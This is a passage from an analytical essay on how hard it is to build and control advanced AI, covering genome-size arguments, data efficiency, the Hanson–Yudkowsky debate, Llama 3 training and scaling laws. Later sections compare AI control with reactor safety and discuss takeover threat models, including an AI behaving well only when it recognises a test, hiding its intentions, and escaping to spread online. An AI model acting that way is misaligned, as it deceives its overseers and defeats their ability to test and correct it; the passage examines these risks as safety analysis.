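about as much as fits on a CD. Kurzweil rounds this to 800 million. Much of the genome is repetitive, and he estimates that a program could compress it to about 50 million bytes without losing anything. He assigns half of that to the brain and equates the resulting 25 million bytes with a million lines of computer code.

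The compressed figure is very rough. Kurzweil puts the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, and at 30 to 100 million in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006). The uncertainty hardly affects his argument, because even the uncompressed genome is small.

When Kurzweil repeated the estimate at a conference in August 2010, the biologist PZ Myers wrote a furious reply, *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Myers argues that the genome does not contain the brain's design. He compares the genome to data and says the program is the whole process of development, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their environment.

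Myers gives the example of RHEB, a small protein with 184 amino acids, which he says Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps control how cells grow and multiply, but biologists could not work this out from its sequence. They had to find out by experiment how it interacts with several other proteins, and Myers says anyone simulating the brain from the genome would need to know the interactions of every protein involved.

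Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He had claimed only that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He made that claim in response to people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code.

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, replied that the size of a seed doesn't limit the complexity of what grows from it. For instance, the number of transistors in an Intel processor can't be used to predict how much software people will write for it. The neurologist Steven Novella (2010) sided mostly with Myers in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*. He objected that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment, because the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and the language areas need to hear language.

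Kurzweil's number does limit how much design evolution can have stored in DNA. The complicated way proteins fold doesn't add to that amount. As a commenter under *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* explains, random DNA also produces proteins that fold in complicated ways, but they are useless. A protein is useful because evolution has selected the right sequence, and that information is in the DNA.

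The genome's size does not limit how much information an adult brain contains, and Kurzweil agrees. He estimates that the brain has 100 trillion connections and that a full record of them would be a million times as large as the genome. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes 37 bits, so listing where each connection leads would take about 460 trillion bytes, some 600,000 times the size of the uncompressed genome.

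The additional information comes partly from chance events during growth and partly from experience. The chance details matter only for copying a particular person's brain, although Myers is right that a network of identical cells with identical connections wouldn't be enough. What comes from experience is essential, but a machine might learn it too. Myers overlooks this possibility in the comparison with a processor. Children learn to talk from ordinary conversation, without needing anyone to program them the way programmers have to write a computer's software.

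A short recipe can also be extremely hard to find. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, which allow 2 to the power of 200 million different sequences, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach one that produces a human brain. The recipe may also take a lot of work to follow, since DNA relies on a living cell, a body and the laws of physics to carry it out. The genome's size therefore makes it doubtful that a mind needs trillions of lines of code, but it doesn't help predict when somebody will build one.

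A machine that learns can get past gaps in human understanding. In 2010, Myers noted that nobody had worked out how to predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence, which he called an essential first step. Ten years later AlphaFold could do this for a great many proteins without a complete theory of folding, though a protein's shape still doesn't reveal everything it does. Also in 2010, Novella cited speech recognition as a technology in which each small improvement was much harder than the last. Neural networks soon made it far more accurate. The complexity brake may have slowed experts' understanding in both fields, but it did not hold back the technology for long.

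### Learning from less data

Kokotajlo says that an argument starting from a feature of the brain is sound only if it shows that powerful AI probably needs the feature and that researchers won't get it soon after neural networks match the brain in size and training time. The second condition is hard to meet because researchers can get a missing feature by using computers to search for a design, making the network larger so that a cruder design is good enough, or borrowing an idea from biology.

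He tests this on data efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Humans seem far more efficient. A child hears about 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is more than 100,000 times as much, although the child also learns from sight, touch and movement.

The gap alone doesn't show that AGI is far off. Kokotajlo points out that a bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would probably soon die, yet aeroplanes work. He then gives a better version of the argument. AI that transforms the world would have to do jobs like running companies, leading armies and designing new chips, and a slow learner would make many expensive mistakes at them. By the time it had enough experience, the world might have changed and made its skills obsolete.

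In this version of the argument, the decades researchers have already spent trying are further evidence that the problem won't be solved quickly. Larger networks learn more from the same data, but the trend suggests that even networks a few orders of magnitude bigger would still fall short of humans. A computer search for a better learning method might take far too long, judging by how long evolution took.

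Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it. He made up its factual claims because they sounded plausible, without checking them, and suspected some were false. He also thinks someone in 1895 could have argued just as persuasively that flying machines would first need a bird's energy efficiency or control in the air.

Progress since then has weakened the claim that data efficiency will take decades. Later in 2021, the year of his essay, a system called EfficientZero learned a set of Atari games from about two hours of play on each and scored higher on average than human testers. But simple games are a narrow test, and a program can replay and analyse its experience far more easily in them than in an office.

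The results of 2026 are more direct evidence on whether powerful AI needs to learn from as little data as humans do. Claude Fable 5.2 can already complete many freelance projects, and it drew up a business plan that impressed Mollick. A model like this doesn't have to learn every job from scratch, because its training covered much of what it needs and it can pick up the rest from documents the user supplies, with no change to its weights. So a model that learns inefficiently in training may still learn quickly on the job.

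The argument still has some force for work that goes on for months. According to Kokotajlo's improved argument, a manager or a general must be able to learn from a few experiences that are hard to get. In Mollick's experiment, the model never had to learn from customers or from its own mistakes.

Comparing a model's training with a single childhood may also be unfair, because evolution gave the child a head start, but the size of the genome limits that head start. At about four bytes per token, Llama 3's training text is roughly 60 trillion bytes, or 80,000 times the size of the human genome, so evolution can't have stored anything close to that much text in a child's DNA. It could have supplied some useful instincts and a better way of learning. If the way of learning accounts for most of the human advantage, its description must fit into a few hundred million bytes at most. Nobody knows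 how long researchers will take to find it or something that works as well.

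## Does training a network avoid designing a mind piece by piece?

Developers don't have to write a neural network's knowledge by hand, because training sets the weights. How much work this saves depends on what intelligence consists of. If it is a vast collection of separate skills, developers may still have to arrange for the network to learn each one. If a few general methods can produce all the skills, developers only need to find those methods and enough computing power to run them.

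### Many tools or a few principles

The economist Robin Hanson thinks intelligence is a vast collection of tools. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he starts from tools in general. Some are useful almost everywhere, but in schools, companies and whole economies, most of the value comes from a very large number of specific ones. Improvements follow the same pattern. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly steadily from about 1800 onwards, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement.

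Hanson doubts that intelligence has a simple secret. He suspects that people who expect one are thinking of elegant academic theories, or of geniuses like the mathematician John von Neumann, when industry and biology would be better guides. In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a passage from Hanson's book that compares brains to cities and economies, where the overall plan matters less than "a mass of capable detail".

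Hanson had debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They mainly argued about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, which depends partly on how many separate discoveries the AI would need to make.

Hanson's example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. But the team never became radically productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need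 "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that intelligence means being able to learn lots of things rather than knowing lots of things. He thought it depended mostly on architecture, by which he meant the general way a mind learns and reasons, and that architecture depended mostly on deep insights. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of their predictions, finds that he thought about ten insights were still missing.

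He drew much of his evidence from human evolution. Humans have brains broadly like those of chimpanzees but have far outcompeted them, which suggests that a few changes in architecture made an enormous difference. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson argues instead that language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and that humans had more use for culture because their hands were free and they ranged more widely. On his account, they could then accumulate insights with no big change in how their brains work. Both explanations fit the same facts, so the comparison with chimpanzees does little to settle which is right.

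They disagree about how steeply value falls from the most useful mental tools to the least. Suppose there are 100,000 tools, ranked by usefulness. If each tool's value is proportional to 1/rank, the top ten supply only 24% of the total value. If it is proportional to 1/rank², they supply 94%. So accepting that there are far more small tools than big ones doesn't settle how much of the value the big ones supply.

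Hanson proposed a rough test ten years before the debate. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, quotes him as saying that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Hanson thought this was very far from the truth.

### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods work best in the end if they can use more and more computation.

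In chess, many researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, but they now train neural networks with only a few built-in assumptions about images.

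Sutton says that building human knowledge into an AI system always helps at first, and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off. Computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. A method that can use the extra computation may overtake one that was well ahead at the start.

His position overlaps with both sides of the 2008 debate. Like Yudkowsky, he wants developers to concentrate on general methods. But he calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex", which is close to Hanson's view, and concludes that developers should build machines that can discover this complexity themselves.

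Sutton and Hanson also attribute much of AI's progress to cheaper hardware. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes came when researchers could afford to run old methods with more computing power. Yudkowsky expected hardware to matter much less, and guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996.

Developers still make choices that reflect human knowledge. Designers built convolutional networks to look for the same patterns in every part of a picture because they knew that an object can appear anywhere. An early 2026 essay on Sutton's argument, published by the economics website Econlib, says that human insight has moved from encoding intelligence directly to shaping and steering systems that learn. That description is fair, but it is compatible with the bitter lesson because, as a commenter under the essay pointed out, Sutton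 advised looking for better learning methods.

### What people specify and what training finds

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 shows what developers design in a model and what training produces. Meta published the model's 405 billion weights and a long technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

The developers had to choose a layout, a score, the data and the amount of computing power. The layout repeats one design across 126 layers, each with about 3.2 billion weights. Another 4 billion or so weights turn tokens into numbers and back. In the main stage of training, the score measured how well the network predicted the next token. The data came to about 15.6 trillion tokens, roughly half of them general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English.

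Training then set the weights. For each one, the program calculates a slope, which measures how much a slight increase in the weight would raise the error. In its simplest form, the adjustment is

new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

If the slope is 0.2 and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.002. Backpropagation makes this practical by calculating the slopes for all the weights together, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network once. If the program had to nudge each of the 405 billion weights separately to see what happened, every adjustment would take 405 billion runs.

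Running the network forwards takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and backpropagation takes about four more. The whole of the main training stage therefore took about

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Nobody at Meta had to write a grammar of French or a list of chemical reactions, because training picked up what it needed from the text. (The claimed proof that learning is intractable would not rule this out, since it has not been shown to apply to human language.)

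The program that trains a network can be very short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has written one that trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of Python, with no external libraries. He says in *microgpt* that this is the full algorithm and "everything else is just efficiency". *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a more practical program by Karpathy, which has about 8,000 lines and includes a chat page. In four hours, and for about $100 in hardware rental, it can train a model that holds a simple conversation.

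The table compares these programs with the human genome and Llama 3. It assumes 40 bytes per line of code, two bytes per weight and four bytes per token.

| Item | Approximate size in bytes |
|---|---|
| microgpt | 8,000 |
| nanochat | 320,000 |
| Human genome, uncompressed | 750 million |
| Weights of the largest Llama 3 model | 810 billion |
| Training text for Llama 3 | 60 trillion |

The weights take up about 100 million times as much space as microgpt, so almost all of the detail in the finished model comes from training.

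However, "just efficiency" covers a great deal of engineering. Even at a generous ten million operations a second, plain Python would take about 120 billion years to train Llama 3. Meta did it in a few months by splitting the work among 16,384 specialised chips, which required far more than 200 lines of software.

Karpathy's program is close to the short page that Hanson asked for in 1998, which supports Yudkowsky. But a programmer who understands every line of it still can't train a leading model. Hanson attributes this sort of gap to the many small insights that experts accumulate over years, which seems right.

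### Predicting a large model from small ones

Developers can estimate how well a large network will predict text before they pay to train it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), from Google DeepMind, derives a formula from more than 400 networks of different sizes. It is an example of a scaling law, a regular relationship between a model's average error and the resources that go into it:

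L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, the average error per token. The error on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The first term, 1.69, is the error that would remain however large the network and its training text became, because nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms shrink as the network and the text grow.

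DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. It gives a lower loss, 1.94, for a network with only 70 billion weights but 1.4 trillion training tokens, which takes a similar amount of computation to train. DeepMind built this smaller network, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. Researchers at Epoch AI later found mistakes in the formula's constants, but their corrected version ranks the two models in the same order.

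Fermi plotted measurements from a growing pile and predicted the layer at which it would become critical. OpenAI made a similar forecast for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. It accurately predicted the model's final loss using smaller models that took at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Fermi learned what he most needed to know about the pile from his calculation, but developers can't tell from a model's loss which jobs it will be able to do, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose a task takes ten steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task in about 3% of attempts (0.7¹⁰). At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. A gradual improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

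Individual abilities don't always improve smoothly as models grow. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 mentions a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well. Scaling laws also don't predict what goals a model will pursue, which is one of the risks of building something nobody fully understands.

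The formula also implies that halving the part of the error that depends on network size takes about eight times as many weights, and halving the part that depends on data takes about twelve times as much text.

### Does the evidence favour Hanson or Yudkowsky?

The success of one general method is the best evidence for Yudkowsky and Sutton's view. The Transformer, a network layout that Google researchers introduced in 2017, now works for text, pictures, speech and proteins. A single language model can write software, prove theorems and draft a business plan without a separate design for each task.

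Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, had much less success. Its developers have collected about 25 million logical statements. In 2008, Hanson admired the project and expected serious attempts at AI to import its knowledge, while Yudkowsky dismissed nearly all of it as bogus. Today's leading models work without Cyc.

Hanson did better on several other questions, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* rates his record slightly better overall. He correctly expected AI systems to end up with similar designs, so that an improvement to one would help others, while Yudkowsky thought such sharing would be difficult. The review also credits Hanson with recognising the importance of computing power.

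The evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without seeing any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate its own practice. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, and choosing that material takes a lot of work. Google's PaLM 2 paper credits 18 people for data, more than for the network's architecture.

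It is also unclear whether most progress comes from a few insights or many. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tries to measure this, starting from an estimate that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The smaller refinements together explained less than a hundredfold improvement. The paper attributes most of the gains it could explain to the Transformer replacing an older type of network, a change whose benefit grows with scale.

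That favours Yudkowsky, at least for the first stage of training. But small refinements matter to anyone paying for the computation. Twenty-five improvements of 20% each make training about 95 times more efficient (1.2²⁵), so a company that ignored them all would need about 95 times as much hardware to keep up.

The abilities of AI systems also remain uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs without human help, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Hanson could argue that if intelligence were a single ability, a system this good at one job should not be so much worse at the other.

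The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because writing the code may be harder. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports that between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. An improving general ability would be expected to produce gains on both, although developers may also have worked on each kind of task.

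The Econlib essay describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which scaling improves average performance but leaves it uneven. One can picture an AI system's knowledge as points on a line, with mistakes more likely in the gaps between them. If one gap is 1 unit wide and another is 9, their average width is 5. But a random question has a 90% chance of landing in the wide gap, so the average gap users encounter is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2. Doubling the number of points might halve both gaps, but nine out of ten questions would still land in the wider one.

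Hanson may be right that a mind needs many specific tools but wrong that people have to design each one. When Anthropic researchers traced how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59, they found two processes working in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit. No engineer designed this arrangement, which looks more like the work of Jacob's tinkerer. A general training method can fill a network with thousands of specific tools like these, and developers may not know they are there.

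Developers still do some of this work piece by piece. A company that wants its model to be good at spreadsheets may write practice tasks with automatic checks, then do the same for web browsers or tax forms. The company is choosing what the model practices rather than designing its internal workings, but each skill that general training doesn't produce takes extra work.

### History matters during training too

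Evolution left the brain with features that depend on accidents of history. Training a network from scratch avoids those particular accidents but introduces others.

R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen showed this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020). They took one copy of BERT, an early language model from Google, and trained it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same data and differed only in the random starting weights of a small added layer and the order of the examples.

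On ordinary test sentences, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences in which two people swap roles, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. "The doctor visited the lawyer", for instance, doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The versions had learned different rules that worked about equally well on familiar sentences, so the usual test didn't reveal the differences.

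Training a network resembles drawing from a Pólya urn, where early chance draws have a lasting effect. But with a network, the overall score can be almost the same after every training run while the underlying behaviour differs.

The order of training can matter in large models as well. When Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, the loss jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers went back to a saved copy from about 100 steps earlier, skipped a few hundred batches of data and carried on. To test whether the text itself was to blame, they trained a different saved copy on the same batches, and the loss didn't jump. The jumps depended on the combination of particular data and the state of the network at the time.

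Early stages of training can also limit what later ones achieve. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained image-recognition networks on blurred pictures and then switched to sharp ones. The networks recovered if the switch came early, but if it came late, they stayed less accurate even after much more training. The researchers compare this to animals whose sight never fully develops because their vision was blocked when they were young.

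Earlier steps are much easier to revisit in training than in evolution. Developers can save a network at any point, return to it and try something else, as the PaLM team did. They can also train small networks with several random seeds and compare them. But a full run of the largest models costs too much to repeat many times, so nobody knows how much their results would vary if the same training were repeated with different seeds.

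### Chips, power and data centres

Training also involves some of the industrial difficulties of a nuclear plant. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of the main training run. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance and updates, but the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, and failures in the chips' high-speed memory caused another 72.

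The individual chips were quite reliable. The 16,384 chips had 220 failures in 54 days, or about one failure per chip every 11 years. But the chips have to work in step, so one failure can stop them all. At the same failure rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about once an hour.

In Perrow's terms the system is tightly coupled, but each failure loses little work. Meta's software saved the network regularly and restarted it from the latest copy, and only three interruptions needed much manual work. The run spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Midday temperatures changed its speed by 1–2%. When thousands of chips paused or restarted together, the power demand could change instantly by tens of megawatts.

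The chips come from one of the most demanding industries. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. According to OpenAI's *AI as a scientific collaborator* (2026), keeping this up takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Sutton's bitter lesson relies on computation getting steadily cheaper, so it depends on a great deal of specialised human knowledge, most of it in chip factories.

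All this takes a great deal of money. The Econlib essay describes investment in AI as one of the largest bets ever made on a technology. Using the finished models is expensive too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents.

The Econlib essay compares investment in AI to the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme. The physicist Niels Bohr reportedly said that making a bomb would mean turning the whole country into a factory. The essay suggests that people underestimated how fast AI would advance partly because they didn't foresee how much companies would spend on it.

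A data centre is easier to expand than a nuclear plant in one respect, because builders can install its thousands of similar machines in batches and start using them before the site is complete. Its electricity supply may be harder to expand. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor had closed in 2019, and its owner needed several years to restart it. A developer who can try out a new training method on a small network within hours may therefore have to wait for a power station before using it at full scale.

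## Is a mind harder to keep under control than a reactor?

A developer with enough chips, electricity and money may be able to build a very capable AI system without knowing what it will do. In chapter 10 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligence with three branches of engineering that allow few mistakes. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the comparisons. Defects in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can grow faster than people can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker who searches for an unusual case the designers missed, and with a superintelligence, the attacker could be the AI itself.

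### What Fermi knew

Chicago Pile-1 had few of the safety measures people now expect of a reactor. It stood in a major city with no containment building, and high school dropouts stacked the bricks to earn money before the draft. Arthur Compton, the physicist who hosted the project, didn't ask the university's president for permission, because the president would have had to refuse.

In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fermi's pile was safe because he knew which quantity governed it and where the limits lay. He stopped raising k, the multiplication factor, at about 1.0006, well below the roughly 1.0065 at which the reaction would have run away. Inspectors and a thick handbook would have been little help if nobody had known about neutrons.

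They admit that Fermi could have been wrong. If some unknown effect had raised k as the pile became more active, the reaction might have grown too fast for anyone to stop. Weapons designers had a similar surprise in 1954 with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb. They expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, according to Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026). They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would not contribute.

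AI developers have no equivalent of k, the rate at which a nuclear reaction multiplies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who has worked on AI safety for nearly a decade, writes in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nuclear scientists know the exact rate at which a reaction grows out of control, but nobody knows at what point an AI system becomes immensely dangerous. Scaling laws forecast a model's average error, but not how it will behave.

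This part of the comparison is sound, although it makes reactors look simpler than they are. At Three Mile Island, heat from radioactive material in the fuel melted the core after the chain reaction had already stopped, so knowing k, the chain reaction's multiplication factor, was not enough to keep the plant safe.

### What makes a superintelligence harder or easier to control

In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list ten differences between superintelligence and nuclear weapons. They point out that a bomb doesn't make plans, improve itself or copy itself, and that building one in a laboratory doesn't let anyone deploy 100,000 copies a week later.

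Planning matters most, because it affects how much developers can learn from tests. Unlike a worn valve, an AI system might behave better during an inspection if it recognised the test and had goals to protect. A clean result would then be weak evidence that the system was safe.

AI models can be copied, which makes them harder to control in some ways and easier in others. A thief can steal a model by taking the file that holds its weights, whereas nobody can smuggle out a reactor, and an AI system that escaped could spread across the internet. But developers can also run a saved copy through the same test thousands of times, or go back to an earlier copy if training goes wrong, and reactor engineers can do neither. Self-improvement makes control harder because developers may learn little about a new version from testing the previous one.

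Other items on the list are about people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that venture-backed companies aren't multiplying the world's nuclear stockpiles tenfold every year, and that world leaders put real work into preventing nuclear war. They add that physicists agree nuclear weapons kill people, whereas AI researchers are divided about the danger of superintelligence. These differences could shrink, and one began to in late 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may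 also be beyond our control".

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI has two advantages over nuclear engineering. One is the freedom to choose how an AI system thinks, though nobody yet understands AI well enough to use it. The other is that AI systems can help with alignment research. They don't expect this to help much either, because they believe people can't tell a good solution to alignment from a bad one and would have to trust the AI that proposed it.

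Kraus thinks they dismiss AI's help too quickly, because a system in the near future might be capable enough to have useful ideas about alignment and still be safe enough to ask. He also objects that the list of differences is just another analogy, and that someone else could choose other features. For instance, nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while the precursors of superintelligence have so far been comparatively harmless chat assistants.

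Kraus is right that counting differences doesn't settle much. But planning deserves more weight than the other differences, because his own optimism is based partly on engineers being able to pause training and try the system on clever test cases.

### Can weaker systems teach anything about stronger ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares say the central difficulty is the gap between "before", when an AI system can't kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it could do both. Developers can learn from failures in the first period, but their methods must already work when the second begins. The supplement compares this with choosing your co-worker Bob as dictator of a country. Making him mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up.

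Critics accept that there is a gap but doubt it is so wide. In the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one commenter says that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Conditions differ between the two countries, but not in ways that affect the machine.

An alignment researcher in the same discussion changes the story about Bob so that there are many Bobs, each more capable than the last, who work first as interns, then as junior employees, then as managers. For the disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher expects failures to appear and grow long before one could be fatal. If disaster still came, it would be because humanity "had many shots and missed them all".

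Another commenter answers that an AI clever enough to take over would not give itself away so foolishly. Developers may also misread the warnings they get. If they train a model until the bad behaviour they can see becomes rare, the decline will look like progress even if the cause remains.

The answer also depends on how AI advances. If each system is a somewhat better version of the one before, developers can check at every step whether their methods still work. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a new kind of AI might instead go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and acknowledges that this view is unusual. In that case, lessons from today's language models might not apply to it.

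Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break. He suspects they are thinking of how human intelligence shot past that of chimpanzees once human brains had grown several times larger. Recent AI progress has been very fast but hasn't come in a single leap. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, climbed in steps, and developers could study the systems at each stage. This supports the critics' view of the current type of AI, though it doesn't rule out a jump later.

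### Does the first serious failure have to be final?

After a reactor accident, engineers elsewhere can learn what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligence, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) defends this claim with examples from spaceflight. The engineers of Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, knew they could never repair it in person, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which cut the radio link they needed to correct the mistake, and they never regained contact.

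NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the physics and had tested the probe on the ground, but no ground test reproduced 11 months in space. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems far less well and face a much bigger change in conditions between testing and use.

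Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, replies that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing. They do this by practising in similar but less dangerous situations. Developers could likewise catch an AI system attempting to take over, stop it and learn from the attempt.

Yudkowsky argues that we can't learn enough from weaker systems, though he doesn't deny that we can learn something. He compares relying on them to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether he can be trusted with a billion. Adler considers a plan to detect failed alignment early and switch the system off, and notes that the plan would have to work the first time it was needed.

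Sam Marks, one of the critics Yudkowsky's defenders accused of misreading him, puts the question in terms of probability. At each level of ability there is some chance of a catastrophe that nobody can undo, and preparation with weaker systems can change that chance. Suppose AI passes through ten such levels, each with a 5% risk. The chance of getting through all of them is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

If preparation cuts the risk to 1% per level, the chance rises to about 90%. These percentages are invented, but they show why it matters how much developers can learn along the way. Several people in the discussion complained that Yudkowsky's essay doesn't help anyone estimate this.

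An AI system might therefore do great damage and still be stopped. Yudkowsky's argument needs only the weaker claim that some failures would be final, which is hard to dispute for a system that could overpower humanity. It remains uncertain whether smaller failures would come first and whether people would respond to them well.

### Is the margin narrow?

A reactor has to operate close to danger, within a margin of about 0.65% that physicists have measured.

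Nobody has measured a corresponding margin for AI. Kraus reports that the book suggests relatively small changes could let a superintelligence break free, but the 0.65% figure is for uranium. A reactor also has to run with k close to 1 to work as a power station, whereas AI models are already useful for paid work at a level of ability that Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider a threat to humanity, so a developer could in principle stop there.

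A better parallel with the chain reaction might be AI that improves AI. If every advance led to more than one further advance of the same size, progress would keep accelerating. But researchers can't yet calculate how many further advances each one leads to, as Fermi could calculate the equivalent number for neutrons in his pile. Slow steps such as building chips might also restrain the process, much as delayed neutrons restrain a reactor.

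Yudkowsky and Soares make a different argument in an imagined conversation about a pile of mysterious warm bricks. Simplicio sees no reason to worry, since scientists can't agree on how many bricks would cause an explosion. Salviati answers that their disagreement should worry him more. Salviati is right that people who don't know where the danger begins should move carefully, but his argument doesn't show that the danger is near or that the safe region is narrow.

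### How engineers estimate the risk of an accident

By the early 1970s, commercial nuclear plants had run for about 15 years without a major accident, so nobody could estimate the risk by counting accidents. *Your Book Review: Safe Enough?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), a review of Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk, describes how a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT instead calculated the risk from the failure rates of a plant's parts, an approach known as *probabilistic risk assessment*. A plant had about 20,000 safety components, and the work took 60 person-years.

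One of the main tools is a *fault tree*. Engineers start at the top with an event they want to avoid, such as damage to the reactor core, and work down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If any one of several rare failures would be enough, they add the probabilities. If several failures have to happen together, they multiply the probabilities, as long as the failures are independent.

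Suppose a plant loses its main cooling once every ten years, and the core is damaged only if two backup pumps then fail as well. If each pump fails to start one time in 100, the expected frequency of core damage is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year,

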